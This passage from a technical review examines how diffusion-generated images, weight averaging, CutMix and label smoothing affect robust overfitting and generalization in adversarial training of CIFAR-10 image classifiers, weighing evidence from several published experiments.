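| 1 million DDPM images | No decline | 60.73 percent, with no training curve |

The preprint's text describes the DDPM curves as with and without averaging, but the caption labels them as without averaging only. The curves show that diffusion images stop the decline by themselves. The preprint gives no score for the same DDPM network without averaging, so we can't tell how much each technique contributed to the 60.73 percent.

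The row without extra images is not a matched baseline either. Those networks trained for 400 epochs with an abrupt learning-rate cut, while the networks that produced the final scores with extra data trained for 800 epochs with a smooth cosine schedule, a larger batch and a different decay rate. The 6.29-point gain with DDPM images therefore includes the effect of these changes. The nine-point gain that Wang and colleagues got from one million EDM images is a cleaner comparison because they kept the recipe the same, apparently with averaging in both runs. Their sensitivity tests vary the batch size, label smoothing and the TRADES weight but leave averaging on.

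The gain from averaging on photographs may not carry over to the final recipes, because they use a different learning-rate schedule. The training curves of Rebuffi and colleagues come from runs that cut the learning rate abruptly and keep it at a tenth of its initial value for the last third of training. The weights keep moving during that time, so the average combines checkpoints that differ. The final recipes instead use a cosine schedule, which reduces the rate smoothly to zero. In the 800-epoch recipe, the average covers the last four epochs, when the rate is below a hundredth of one percent of its initial value. The weights hardly move in those epochs, so the averaged network and the latest one should be nearly identical at the end of training. This is inferred from the schedule rather than measured, but it suggests that averaging adds little to the last checkpoint in these recipes,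 with or without generated images.

The same reasoning could explain why averaging didn't narrow the decline in Wang and colleagues' baseline, which also uses a cosine schedule. Averaging helps most when the learning rate is high, as it probably still was when their network reached its best accuracy early in training. The rate was low by the end, when averaging helps least, so averaging may even have widened the gap between best and final accuracy. Gowal and colleagues remark that early stopping isn't necessary with a cosine schedule, but Wang and colleagues' baseline shows that this doesn't hold without extra data.

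Averaging also makes small best-last gaps look smaller. With a decay rate of 0.995 and a batch size of 512, about 61 percent of the average carries over from one epoch to the next, so its test accuracy fluctuates less than that of the latest weights. Gowal's team noted in earlier work that averaging makes the choice of stopping point less critical. Unaveraged networks would probably show somewhat larger gaps than the 0.1 or 0.2 points that Wang and colleagues measured with 500,000 or more images, because fluctuations inflate the gap.

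### Augmentation when the data already prevents overfitting

If CutMix helps weight averaging mainly by keeping robust accuracy steady during training, it should add little when generated images already do this. The figures below compare CutMix with padding and cropping. All the networks use weight averaging. The attack is the AutoAttack mixture, except in the EDM row, which uses AutoAttack alone.

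| Extra images | Network | Padding and cropping (%) | CutMix (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 3.06 |
| None | WRN-70-16 | 57.17 | 60.07 | 2.90 |
| 500,000 photographs | WRN-28-10 | 63.05 | 62.06 | −0.99 |
| 500,000 photographs | WRN-70-16 | 65.88 | 66.56 | 0.68 |
| 1 million DDPM images | WRN-28-10 | 60.73 | 60.73 | 0.00 |
| 1 million DDPM images | WRN-70-16 | 63.58 | 64.20 | 0.62 |
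| 1 million EDM images | WRN-28-10 | 63.35 | 62.81 | −0.54 |

For the smaller network, a three-point gain becomes no gain or a loss. Wang and colleagues also tried Cutout, two automatically tuned mixtures of transformations, and a method designed for adversarial training. With one million EDM images, none beat padding and cropping.

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the losses to the WRN-28-10 being too small to use both the extra images and the altered ones. That would also explain why the larger WRN-70-16 still gains more than half a point from CutMix. But the WRN-70-16 may still overfit slightly with a million generated images, in which case CutMix could help by reducing that overfitting. Training curves for the WRN-70-16 without averaging would show which explanation is right.

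## Label smoothing with generated data

The recipe of Wang and colleagues has another ingredient that could limit overfitting. Their classifiers train on slightly softened labels, a technique called label smoothing. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\gamma$, label smoothing replaces a one-hot label $y$ with

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\gamma)\,y + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a smoothing factor of 0.1 turns the label "cat" into a probability of 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each of the nine other classes. A factor of 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.04.

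With a one-hot label, cross-entropy keeps falling as the network's confidence in the labeled class approaches 1, so training can always lower the loss by pushing the network's scores further apart. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the network gives the labeled class a probability of 0.91, and it rises to 0.82 if that probability reaches 0.999.

### Why softer labels might help

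Dong and colleagues trace robust overfitting to one-hot labels that no longer suit an image once an attack alters it. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as a hidden form of label noise. Li (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, also connects robust overfitting to excessive memorization of noisy labels.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* also describes robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time, in which test error would eventually fall again. Wang and colleagues' runs without generated images show no sign of this second descent even after 800 epochs, although it might need much longer training.

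If noisy labels are the cause, label smoothing corrects them only crudely, because it gives "dog" and "truck" the same 0.01 for a cat image, whichever class the attack has pushed the image towards. It also acts mainly late in fitting an image, because the loss pushes up the labelled class's score in proportion to the target probability minus the predicted one. When the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999 with a one-hot label and 0.909 with smoothing, so the network still learns the hard image almost as fast. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1 with a one-hot label and 0.01 with smoothing. Smoothing therefore limits the network's confidence but hardly stops it from memorizing the label.

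In the TRADES loss, which Wang and colleagues use, smoothing affects attacked images even less directly. The label appears only in the term for clean images, so smoothing it limits confidence on attacked images only through the clean prediction.

### Distillation and pseudo-labels

Knowledge distillation also softens the target, but it takes the probabilities from a second network, the teacher. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* writes adversarial training with distillation as

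$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)/T,\ f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)/T\big)$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the teacher, $\lambda$ sets its influence and the temperature $T$ controls how soft its predictions are. A teacher can give an attacked cat a probability of 0.2 for dog and almost nothing for truck, which label smoothing can't do. In self-distillation the teacher is an earlier or separately trained copy of the same kind of network. The temporal ensembling penalty of Dong and colleagues is a close relative, since it uses the network's own past predictions.

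Label smoothing is a special case of distillation. The distillation loss equals cross-entropy with a smoothing factor of $\lambda$, apart from an additive constant, when the teacher gives every class the same probability, the temperature is 1 and the divergence runs from the teacher's distribution to the network's.

Pseudo-labels only supply a missing class and are usually one-hot, so researchers can smooth them like any other label. Wang and colleagues smooth the class labels that come with their diffusion images.

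### Evidence without extra data

Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues as an example of label smoothing against robust overfitting, but its softened targets come from teacher networks. Chen and colleagues combine distillation, which smooths the network's output scores, with stochastic weight averaging, which smooths its weights. According to AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, a summary of the paper, the loss has three weighted terms: one for ordinary adversarial training, one that pulls the network towards an adversarially trained teacher, and one that pulls it towards a teacher that had ordinary training. Chen and colleagues suspected that robust overfitting comes partly from the network fitting too closely to the attacked images generated early in training.

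Chen and colleagues tested the combination on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with PGD training, TRADES and single-step FGSM. They report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 typically loses seven or eight points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after its peak, so such small robust gains are probably measured against the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training. If so, they show a slightly higher peak but are weak evidence about the gap between the best and last checkpoints.

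Chen and colleagues conclude that their method mitigates robust overfitting and gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than early stopping, but those gains come from distillation and weight averaging together. The penalty of Dong and colleagues is more direct evidence for softened targets alone, because it removed most of the best-last gap by itself. Neither experiment tested plain label smoothing. AI-Scholar describes one comparison with label smoothing, a two-dimensional map of the network's outputs in which distillation separated the classes better, but this is weak evidence because such maps distort distances.

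The 50,000-image baseline of Wang and colleagues is a harder test for plain smoothing. They report setting the smoothing factor to 0.1 throughout their experiments, which should include the runs without generated images. If so, the network that lost about nine points had smoothed labels as well as averaged weights, and smoothing at this strength did not prevent robust overfitting. In 2025, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* noted that there was still no unified explanation of how softened labels raise peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting.

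### Smoothing with one million generated images

Wang and colleagues varied the smoothing factor for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 with one million EDM images. The last column is the difference between the results under the two attacks, calculated from their figures.

| Smoothing factor | Clean (%) | PGD-40 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | PGD-40 minus AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
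| 0 | 90.40 | 64.32 | 62.83 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 91.12 | 64.61 | 63.35 | 1.26 |
| 0.2 | 91.23 | 64.38 | 63.27 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 91.06 | 64.35 | 63.12 | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | 90.82 | 64.15 | 62.87 | 1.28 |

A smoothing factor of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.52 points. If accuracy varies as much between runs without smoothing as it does between the repeated runs with a factor of 0.1, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, so the gain is about three times the noise and probably real. The 0.08-point difference between factors of 0.1 and 0.2 is too small to be meaningful. At 0.4, almost all of the gain in robust accuracy disappears, which Wang and colleagues attribute to heavy smoothing erasing information in the network's output scores.

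The gain is small compared with the effect of other settings. Tuning the TRADES weight added about twice as much, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 percent.

The generated images matter far more than label smoothing. The network trained on them without smoothing reached 62.83 percent, 8.46 points above the best checkpoint trained on the original images alone, even though that checkpoint apparently used smoothed labels.

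The experiment gives one accuracy for each factor, so it doesn't measure the gap between the best and last checkpoints. The 63.35 percent for a factor of 0.1 matches the best checkpoint in the pool-size experiment, where the last checkpoint reached 63.50 percent. The network without smoothing therefore may or may not have declined after reaching 62.83 percent. Evaluating its last checkpoint would show whether a million generated images stop the decline without smoothing.

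### Attacks that smoothing can mislead

Robustness gains from label smoothing need to be tested with a strong attack, because early results for smoothing without adversarial training did not hold up. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, found that smoothing improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN against four attacks, including FGSM. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, added random noise to the images alongside simple regularizers such as smoothing. They reported robustness that often exceeded that of adversarial training, without using any adversarial examples.

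*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concluded that this robustness was incomplete, because larger attack steps, random restarts and different starting points broke the smoothed networks. Smoothing had made the gradients less useful to the attack without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. Distillation carries a similar risk. *LTD* (2021) describes gradient masking as a common problem of defensive distillation, an early defence based on softened targets. It tries to avoid the problem by using a relatively low temperature for the teacher and a fixed one for the student.

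Smoothing can also make an attack work better, because it discourages the extreme confidence that Croce and Hein found makes PGD's gradients vanish. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict for any one network. This is a good reason to rely on AutoAttack, because its four attacks do not all depend on gradients or on the scale of the scores.

The AutoAttack results suggest that the gain from label smoothing in Wang and colleagues' experiment is real. Smoothing raised accuracy by 0.52 points under AutoAttack and 0.29 under PGD-40. If it had only made PGD-40 less effective, without making the networks more robust, accuracy would have risen more under PGD-40. The difference in accuracy between the two attacks was also smaller at every smoothing factor than without smoothing. Unlike the networks in the 2019 studies, these were trained on attacked images.

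Chen and colleagues checked for gradient masking with transfer attacks, which create perturbations on one network and apply them to another. If such attacks succeed more often than direct ones, masking is likely. Chen and colleagues' released code measures robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

### Wrong labels on generated images

Another possible reason to smooth the labels of generated images is that some of them are wrong. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels in a pool is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes. Given only the label, a network should then assign a probability of $1-\eta$ to the labelled class and $\eta/9$ to each other class. Label smoothing with factor $\gamma$ gives exactly these probabilities when $\eta = 0.9\,\gamma$, so a factor of 0.1 suits a pool in which 9 percent of the labels are wrong.

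Wang and colleagues' filtered pool probably has fewer errors than that. Their labelling classifier was 96.15 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 test images, and in the class-conditional pool it only filtered images that already had labels. A 4 percent error rate would call for a smoothing factor of about 0.04, but they tested no values between 0 and 0.1. Real labelling errors are also concentrated among similar classes such as cat and dog, which uniform smoothing ignores.

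Gowal's team tested the idea directly in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), using real photographs with pseudo-labels instead of diffusion images. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training and filled half of each batch with photographs from a set of 500,000. They smoothed only the pseudo-labels in one series of runs and only the labels of the original images in another. They also smoothed the original labels in runs without extra photographs. The figures are robust accuracy in percent under a mixture of AutoAttack and another targeted attack, with early stopping.

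| Smoothing factor | Extra photographs, pseudo-labels smoothed | Extra photographs, original labels smoothed | No extra photographs, original labels smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.41 | 58.41 | 50.80 |
| 0.01 | 57.97 | 58.86 | 50.65 |
| 0.02 | 57.98 | 58.46 | 51.13 |
| 0.05 | 57.65 | 58.34 | 50.91 |
| 0.1 | 57.72 | 58.66 | 50.26 |
| 0.2 | 58.10 | 58.89 | 51.25 |

All five runs with smoothed pseudo-labels scored below the unsmoothed run, by 0.53 points on average. Smoothing the original labels, which are almost all correct, made little difference, raising the score by an average of 0.23 points with extra photographs and 0.04 without. The unsmoothed runs have standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.23 points, so the individual differences are mostly noise. Still, if smoothing protected against wrong labels, it should have helped most on the pseudo-labels, and these results don't show that it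 did.

The result may not fully carry over to the diffusion recipes. Gowal's team applied the smoothed label to the attacked image, whereas TRADES applies it to the clean one. Wang and colleagues do not describe smoothing the labels of original and generated images separately, so their half-point gain could come from smoothing either set.

Wrong labels may also do too little harm for smoothing to help much. When Gowal and colleagues switched to a much less accurate labeller, robust accuracy with DDPM images fell by only about 0.12 points for each point of labelling accuracy lost. At that rate, perfect labels would add about half a point, and smoothing cannot identify the wrong labels. Smoothing could matter more in pools of five million images or more, which Wang and colleagues did not filter, but they varied the smoothing factor only with the filtered set of one million.

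### Softer labels than smoothing provides

A teacher's probabilities could give each generated image a label that reflects which classes it resembles. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) compares such soft labels with hard ones in dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images per class. Soft labels matched or beat hard ones in accuracy at every set size, with images from two diffusion-based generators. The paper is inconsistent about which set sizes benefit most, since its text emphasises medium and large sets while a figure caption emphasises the smallest.

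That comparison used ordinary training on very small sets, where a network trains on each image many times and can easily become overconfident. Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on each image in the largest pools a few times at most, so soft labels would have less overconfidence to correct. Soft labels might still help with attacked images near a class boundary, where a one-hot label fits badly even the first time the network trains on the image.

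## The gap that remains between training and test robustness

A network with a best-last gap of zero can still be much more robust on its training images than on new ones. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images, this robust generalization gap stopped narrowing at about 500,000 images without closing.

This gap has two sources, and only one of them responds to more images. Take a network trained only on generated images. Let $A_{\text{pool}}$ be its robust accuracy on the pool it trained on, $A_{\text{fresh}}$ its robust accuracy on new images from the same generator, and $A_{\text{test}}$ its robust accuracy on real test images. Then

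$$A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{test}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{fresh}} - A_{\text{test}})}_{\text{generator gap}}$$

The sampling gap arises because the pool is finite and the network fits peculiarities of its images. A larger pool shrinks this gap because each peculiarity carries less weight and the network sees each image fewer times. The generator gap arises because generated images differ from real photographs, and a larger pool from the same generator contains the same differences. Four invented cases illustrate this, with robust accuracy in percent and gaps in points.

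| Generator | Pool size | Pool images | Fresh generated images | Real test images | Sampling gap | Generator gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90 | 60 | 52 | 30 | 8 |
| A | 1 million | 75 | 68 | 60 | 7 | 8 |
| A | 50 million | 71 | 70 | 62 | 1 | 8 |
| B (better) | 50 million | 71 | 70 | 67 | 1 | 3 |

With generator A, the total gap falls from 38 points to 9, and lowering it much further requires a better generator, however many images the pool contains. Treating the generator gap as a constant 8 points is a simplification, since it can change as the network learns more of the patterns specific to the generator's images. It can be negative if the generated images are harder to classify than real ones.

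In practice, training recipes also include original images in every batch. These images come from the same source as the test images, so they have a sampling gap but no generator gap.

### Testing on new generated images

Gowal and colleagues measured the generator gap directly in an appendix. They trained a WRN-28-10 on generated images alone, varied the number of images, and tested each network on the CIFAR-10 test set and on 10,000 generated images held out of training. More images generally improved robustness with both generators they tried. The figures below are for the networks whose accuracies and gaps are reported in the paper's text. The accuracy on held-out generated images is the sum of the other two columns.

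| Generator | Held-out generated images (%) | CIFAR-10 test images (%) | Generator gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 64.17 | 58.43 | 5.74 |
| BigGAN | 94.95 | 43.34 | 51.61 |

The network trained on BigGAN images is almost perfectly robust on new BigGAN images but less robust on real photographs than a network trained on the 50,000 originals. Gowal and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the BigGAN samples. It differs from robust overfitting because the network is robust on images that were not in its training set. They suggest that BigGAN images are easy to classify robustly because they lack diversity. If so, the new images may also closely resemble some of the training images, and the test would then underestimate the sampling gap.

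The DDPM's 5.74-point gap is small compared with the gap of more than 50 points that Wang and colleagues' network showed without generated data. The DDPM network fails on about 36 percent of attacked images from the distribution it trained on. Most of its errors therefore come from the difficulty of the task for this network, rather than from memorizing the pool or from the difference between generated and real images.

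Two details of the test may inflate the measured gaps. The labels of the DDPM images come from a standard classifier, so a network that copies its mistakes counts as correct on generated images and as wrong on real ones. This classifier mislabels about 4 percent of real test images, although the network would probably misclassify many of those under attack anyway. Gowal and colleagues also filtered the BigGAN pool, keeping only the fifth of images the classifier was most confident about. If the held-out images went through the same filter, some of the 95 percent comes from selecting easy images.

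*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* also studies the transfer of robustness from synthetic to real data as a separate question, along with how to choose a generative model or individual samples.

### What a generator has to get right

Gowal and colleagues also set out conditions under which training on generated images is as good as training on real ones. Their analysis averages the loss over everything the generator could produce, not over a finite pool, so it concerns the generator gap only. An earlier version by Rebuffi and colleagues, under the heading "Randomness is Enough", had three conditions. The later paper has four:

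1. Accurate labels: the labelling classifier is right on every realistic image.
2. Matching distribution: the generator produces every kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.
3. No adversarial samples: the generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation limit of a realistic one but gets a different label.
4. Coverage: the generator has some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of realistic images.

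For a network of limited size, conditions 1 and 2 are enough, because training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones. A network of unlimited capacity does not need the matching distribution if the other three conditions hold. Without conflicting labels, it can reach zero robust error on generated images. Coverage then guarantees that training included every region of realistic images, so its error on real images is also zero.

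The argument depends on the network reaching zero error. A network that classifies 64 percent of attacked images correctly is not fitting all of them, and training does little to direct its capacity toward images that the generator rarely produces.

Gowal and colleagues' experiment with blurry Gaussian pictures, which raised robust accuracy by up to 0.93 points, was meant to show how little realism is needed. For each class, they compressed the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each, fitted a Gaussian distribution to those numbers, drew 100,000 samples and converted them back into pictures. Robust accuracy improved at every share of original images between 50 and 90 percent and fell at lower shares. The best gain is only about twice the 0.39-point standard deviation between repeated runs, but the improvement across the whole range makes chance a less likely explanation. The pictures don't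 strictly satisfy the coverage condition because images rebuilt from 200 numbers can't contain the fine detail of real photographs, so the theorem doesn't fully explain why they help.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, offer an explanation that also covers finite pools. They split the excess robust error of a classifier trained with generated data into a label cost, caused by wrong labels, and a generator cost. For $n_1$ original and $n_2$ generated images, mixed at an original-to-generated ratio $r$, the generator cost is roughly proportional to

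$$(1-r)^2\,\|b\|^2 \;+\; r^2\,\frac{V_{\text{real}}}{n_1} \;+\; (1-r)^2\,\frac{V_{\text{gen}}}{n_2}$$

Here $b$ is the average gradient of the adversarial loss on generated images, computed at the weights that would be best for real images. It is zero for a perfect generator. $V_{\text{real}}$ and $V_{\text{gen}}$ measure how much the gradient varies from image to image. Xing and colleagues write the formula with a weight on the generated images, and this version uses the equivalent ratio instead.

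Only the last term shrinks as the pool grows. The bias $b$, the counterpart of the generator gap, stays, and the ratio determines how much it counts. The bias term is multiplied by 0.04 at a ratio of 0.8, compared with 0.49 at a ratio of 0.3. This fits the results of Gowal's and Wang's teams, in which blurry pictures worked best at 0.8 and diffusion images at about 0.3. Xing and colleagues also prove that, with the best weight, a larger pool always helps, however poor the generator.

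They tested the weighting on a two-class problem, aeroplanes against cars, with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and between 200 and 18,000 unlabelled ones. Half of the unlabelled images showed other classes, to imitate a poor generator. With equal weights, robust accuracy fell from 78.5 to 76.1 percent as the unlabelled images increased from 200 to 2,000. With the best weight, it rose from 78.7 to 79.6 percent over the same range and reached 87.5 percent with all 18,000. The fall with equal weights is hardly larger than its standard error of 1.7 points, but the best weight beat equal weights however many unlabelled images they used.

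The error that pseudo-labels add may explain why generated images help adversarial training more than ordinary training. In this theory, a classifier trained without attacks on pseudo-labelled images ends up with all of the labeller's error, so the extra images don't improve it. Under attack, the labeller's error matters less, and the error it adds is smaller than the error of adversarial training on the original images alone.

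These results are for linear and logistic regression with $\ell_2$ attacks. The main theorem also assumes that the generator is independent of the original images, but a diffusion model trained on those images is not. Xing and colleagues work out one case without that assumption, in which the generator exploits a known regularity in the data that plain adversarial training cannot use. Xing's *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks.

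### Generator quality

To compute a generator's FID, researchers pass real and generated images through an Inception network, a standard image classifier, and record 2,048 internal features for each image. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of these features for real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for generated images, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

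FID is zero when the feature means and covariances of the real and generated images match. Wang and colleagues' sampling-step experiment shows how robust accuracy changes with FID for class-conditional and unconditional models.

| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | AutoAttack (%) | FID, unconditional | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 61.92 |
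| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24 | 2.00 | 62.31 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 62.24 |

The five-step AutoAttack figures are slightly higher than the PGD-40 figures for the same networks. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so its figures should be lower, and these may be about half a point too high. The pattern is still clear. Going from five steps to ten adds about five points of robust accuracy, and from ten to twenty adds half a point. Beyond twenty steps, FID and robust accuracy both get slightly worse. Since the pool size and the recipe stay the same, most of the difference should come from the generator gap, although Wang and colleagues did not test these networks on fresh generated images.

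Another experiment used one trained diffusion model and changed only the sampling procedure. As FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then 2.98, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53 to 61.29 and then 61.46 percent.

A generator with a better FID doesn't always produce a more robust classifier. Class-conditional images made in ten steps have a worse FID than unconditional images made in twenty (2.48 against 1.96) but gave a more robust classifier, perhaps because of their better labels. Gowal and colleagues found a larger discrepancy with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Its FID of 2.57 was better than the DDPM's 3.15, but its images gave 58.17 percent robust accuracy, compared with 60.73 percent for the DDPM. FID compares generated images with the training set, so a generator that copied the training set would score almost perfectly and add nothing new. Gowal and colleagues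 saw slight signs of such memorization in StyleGAN2, whose images were nearest to a training image 28.13 percent of the time and to a test image 27.22 percent. That difference seems too small to account for 2.6 points of robust accuracy. Choosing a generator by FID alone is therefore risky. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) covers selection criteria, among other subjects.

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues gives an estimate of what a perfect generator would achieve. In their formula, the loss that remains with an unlimited network and unlimited images is

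$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa}$$

where $E$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. At an FID of zero, $E$ is still left, and they convert it into a robust accuracy of about 90 percent. In a small study, people also got about 90 percent of attacked images right, because roughly one attack in ten changes the picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Some of the errors on attacked test images are therefore not a failure of the classifier or of the generator. The 90 percent is a long extrapolation, since their best network reached 74 percent and their best generator had an FID of 1.65.

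### Why the gains level off

Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to limited model capacity, and capacity does matter. When Gowal and colleagues trained three networks on 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs, robust accuracy rose with network size, from 58.50 percent for a ResNet-18 to 63.38 percent for a WRN-28-10 and 66.10 percent for a WRN-70-16. On ImageNet, five million generated images added 0.86 points for a ResNet-152 and 0.18 points for the smaller ResNet-50.

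But limited network capacity can't easily explain the remaining robust generalization gap, because a network too small to fit its training images has low robust accuracy on them, which narrows the gap. The gains from longer training also weaken the capacity explanation.

Generator quality is another limit. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with one million EDM images for 400 epochs and reached 63.35 percent, about the same as Gowal and colleagues' network with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. The recipes differ in other ways, including the labels, but a hundred times as many images from the older generator brought no advantage.

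The two limits interact: in one experiment by Gowal and colleagues, network capacity mattered most when the generator was poor. They used BigGAN images in place of real photographs and trained on a mixture that was 99 percent Gaussian images. Once the remaining 1 percent covered all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 beat a ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. When they trained mostly on BigGAN images instead, networks of every size came close to zero robust error. However, BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify under attack, so small networks would not do as well on real photographs even with a perfect generator.

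The original images may impose a third limit. In the formula of Xing and colleagues, if real and generated images vary equally, the originals at a ratio of 0.3 contribute more noise than the generated images once the pool exceeds about 270,000. Expanding the pool from 500,000 images to an infinite number would remove only about a third of the remaining noise. The formula describes a linear model, so it can't predict where a deep network levels off, but it shows that gains can fade even without a limit on model capacity.

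### How generated images change the features

Huang and colleagues examined trained networks to see what generated images change. They took the 640 features that the last layer of a WRN-28-10 computes for each image, found the directions along which these features vary most, kept only the top $K$ directions, and measured how well the network still classified. The classification dimension is the smallest $K$ that recovers 99 percent of the original clean accuracy, and the robust dimension is the $K$ that gives the highest robust accuracy. The robust dimension can be smaller than 640 because attacks seem to exploit the less important directions, so removing those can make the network more robust.

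| Training on CIFAR-10 | Classification dimension | Robust dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 14 | 9 |
| Originals only, with diffusion features | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With generated images and diffusion features | 15 | 23 |

The rows with diffusion features use Huang and colleagues' feature-matching method. Generated images alone reduce the classification dimension from 14 to 11, and Huang and colleagues conclude that they help the network learn low-rank features, which use few directions and generalize well. The two dimensions are also equal, at 11. In the network trained only on original images, the tenth to fourteenth directions help clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, and generated images seem to remove this conflict.

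This is modest evidence that low rank improves robustness. The ranks differ by a few directions, and Huang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. Low rank also can't be necessary for robustness, because matching diffusion features made the network more robust while tripling its classification dimension. A network may need fewer directions when its training images are easier.

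Huang and colleagues suggest this themselves, citing earlier work that found diffusion images easier to classify than real ones. The higher accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' DDPM network on generated images also suggests this. Wang and colleagues concluded instead that some EDM images are hard to classify robustly, because robust accuracy on the training images fell as the pool grew. But that accuracy would also fall if the network saw each image fewer times and memorized less.

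In a second analysis, on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's features from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the features more accurately when the network had trained on generated images. One hypothesis is that attackers exploit the overlap between features that results when a network packs too many of them into too few directions. Features that are easier to separate would then leave attackers less to exploit.

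Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. The sampling-step experiment supports this view only for generators that are already good. Lowering the FID from 2.48 to 1.82 added half a point, but using images with an FID of 35.54 lost more than five points.

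## Whether robust overfitting is removed or postponed

In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues write that images from their diffusion model eliminate robust overfitting. In their section on training length they write that enough data "effectively mitigates" it, and in their section on pool size that a growing pool alleviates it. Other researchers' wording varies as much. Rebuffi and colleagues wrote that the problem "completely disappears" with 500,000 extra photographs, while Huang and colleagues called the diffusion recipe arguably the most effective way to mitigate it. These words cover three claims that need different evidence:

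- Finite runs: with enough extra images, robust test accuracy does not decline before the end of the runs that researchers have tried.
- Reuse: it does not decline however many times the classifier goes through a fixed pool.
- Fresh images: it does not decline if no image ever comes up twice.

Wang and colleagues' measurements establish the finite-run claim for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. With 500,000 or more generated images, the best and last checkpoints in their pool-size experiment differ by less than 0.2 points under both attacks. These results don't establish the reuse claim. If it is false, generated data only postpones robust overfitting, and anyone who trains long enough on the same pool will eventually see it. The fresh-image claim matters to people who can generate images as fast as their classifier uses them.

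### Passes and decline

Every run in the pool-size experiment processed 20 million images, so a larger pool meant fewer passes over each generated image. Wang and colleagues do not report passes, so the averages below are calculated from their settings, by dividing the number of images processed by the number of different original and generated images in the run. The learning rates assume a plain cosine schedule that falls to zero.

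| Generated images | Passes per generated image | Average passes, whole run | Average passes by the best epoch | Learning rate at the best epoch (% of initial) | PGD-40 best-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 400 | 91 | 88 | 9.19 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 200 | 86 | 61 | 6.94 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 133 | 91 | 23 | 4.90 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 80 | 73 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 36 | 36 | under 0.1 | 0.16 |
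| 1 million | 14 | 19 | 19 | under 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1 | 0.08 |

Every run with generated images trained the network on each original image 120 times, so the number of passes over the originals cannot explain why the gap shrinks from one row to the next.

### The case for postponement

The argument that generated images only delay the decline has four premises:

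1. The more often a run repeats its images, the larger the decline.
2. Robust accuracy peaks after about the same number of passes, whatever the size of the pool.
3. The runs with 500,000 or more images end long before they reach that number.
4. If they did reach it, they would decline as the runs with smaller pools do.

The gaps in the table support the first premise. The decline also grows with the number of passes the network makes after its peak. Runs that continued for about 7, 42, 115 and 309 average passes after the best epoch lost 1.37, 4.90, 6.94 and 9.19 points. The decline eventually levels off, since doubling the length of the run without generated images did not increase it.

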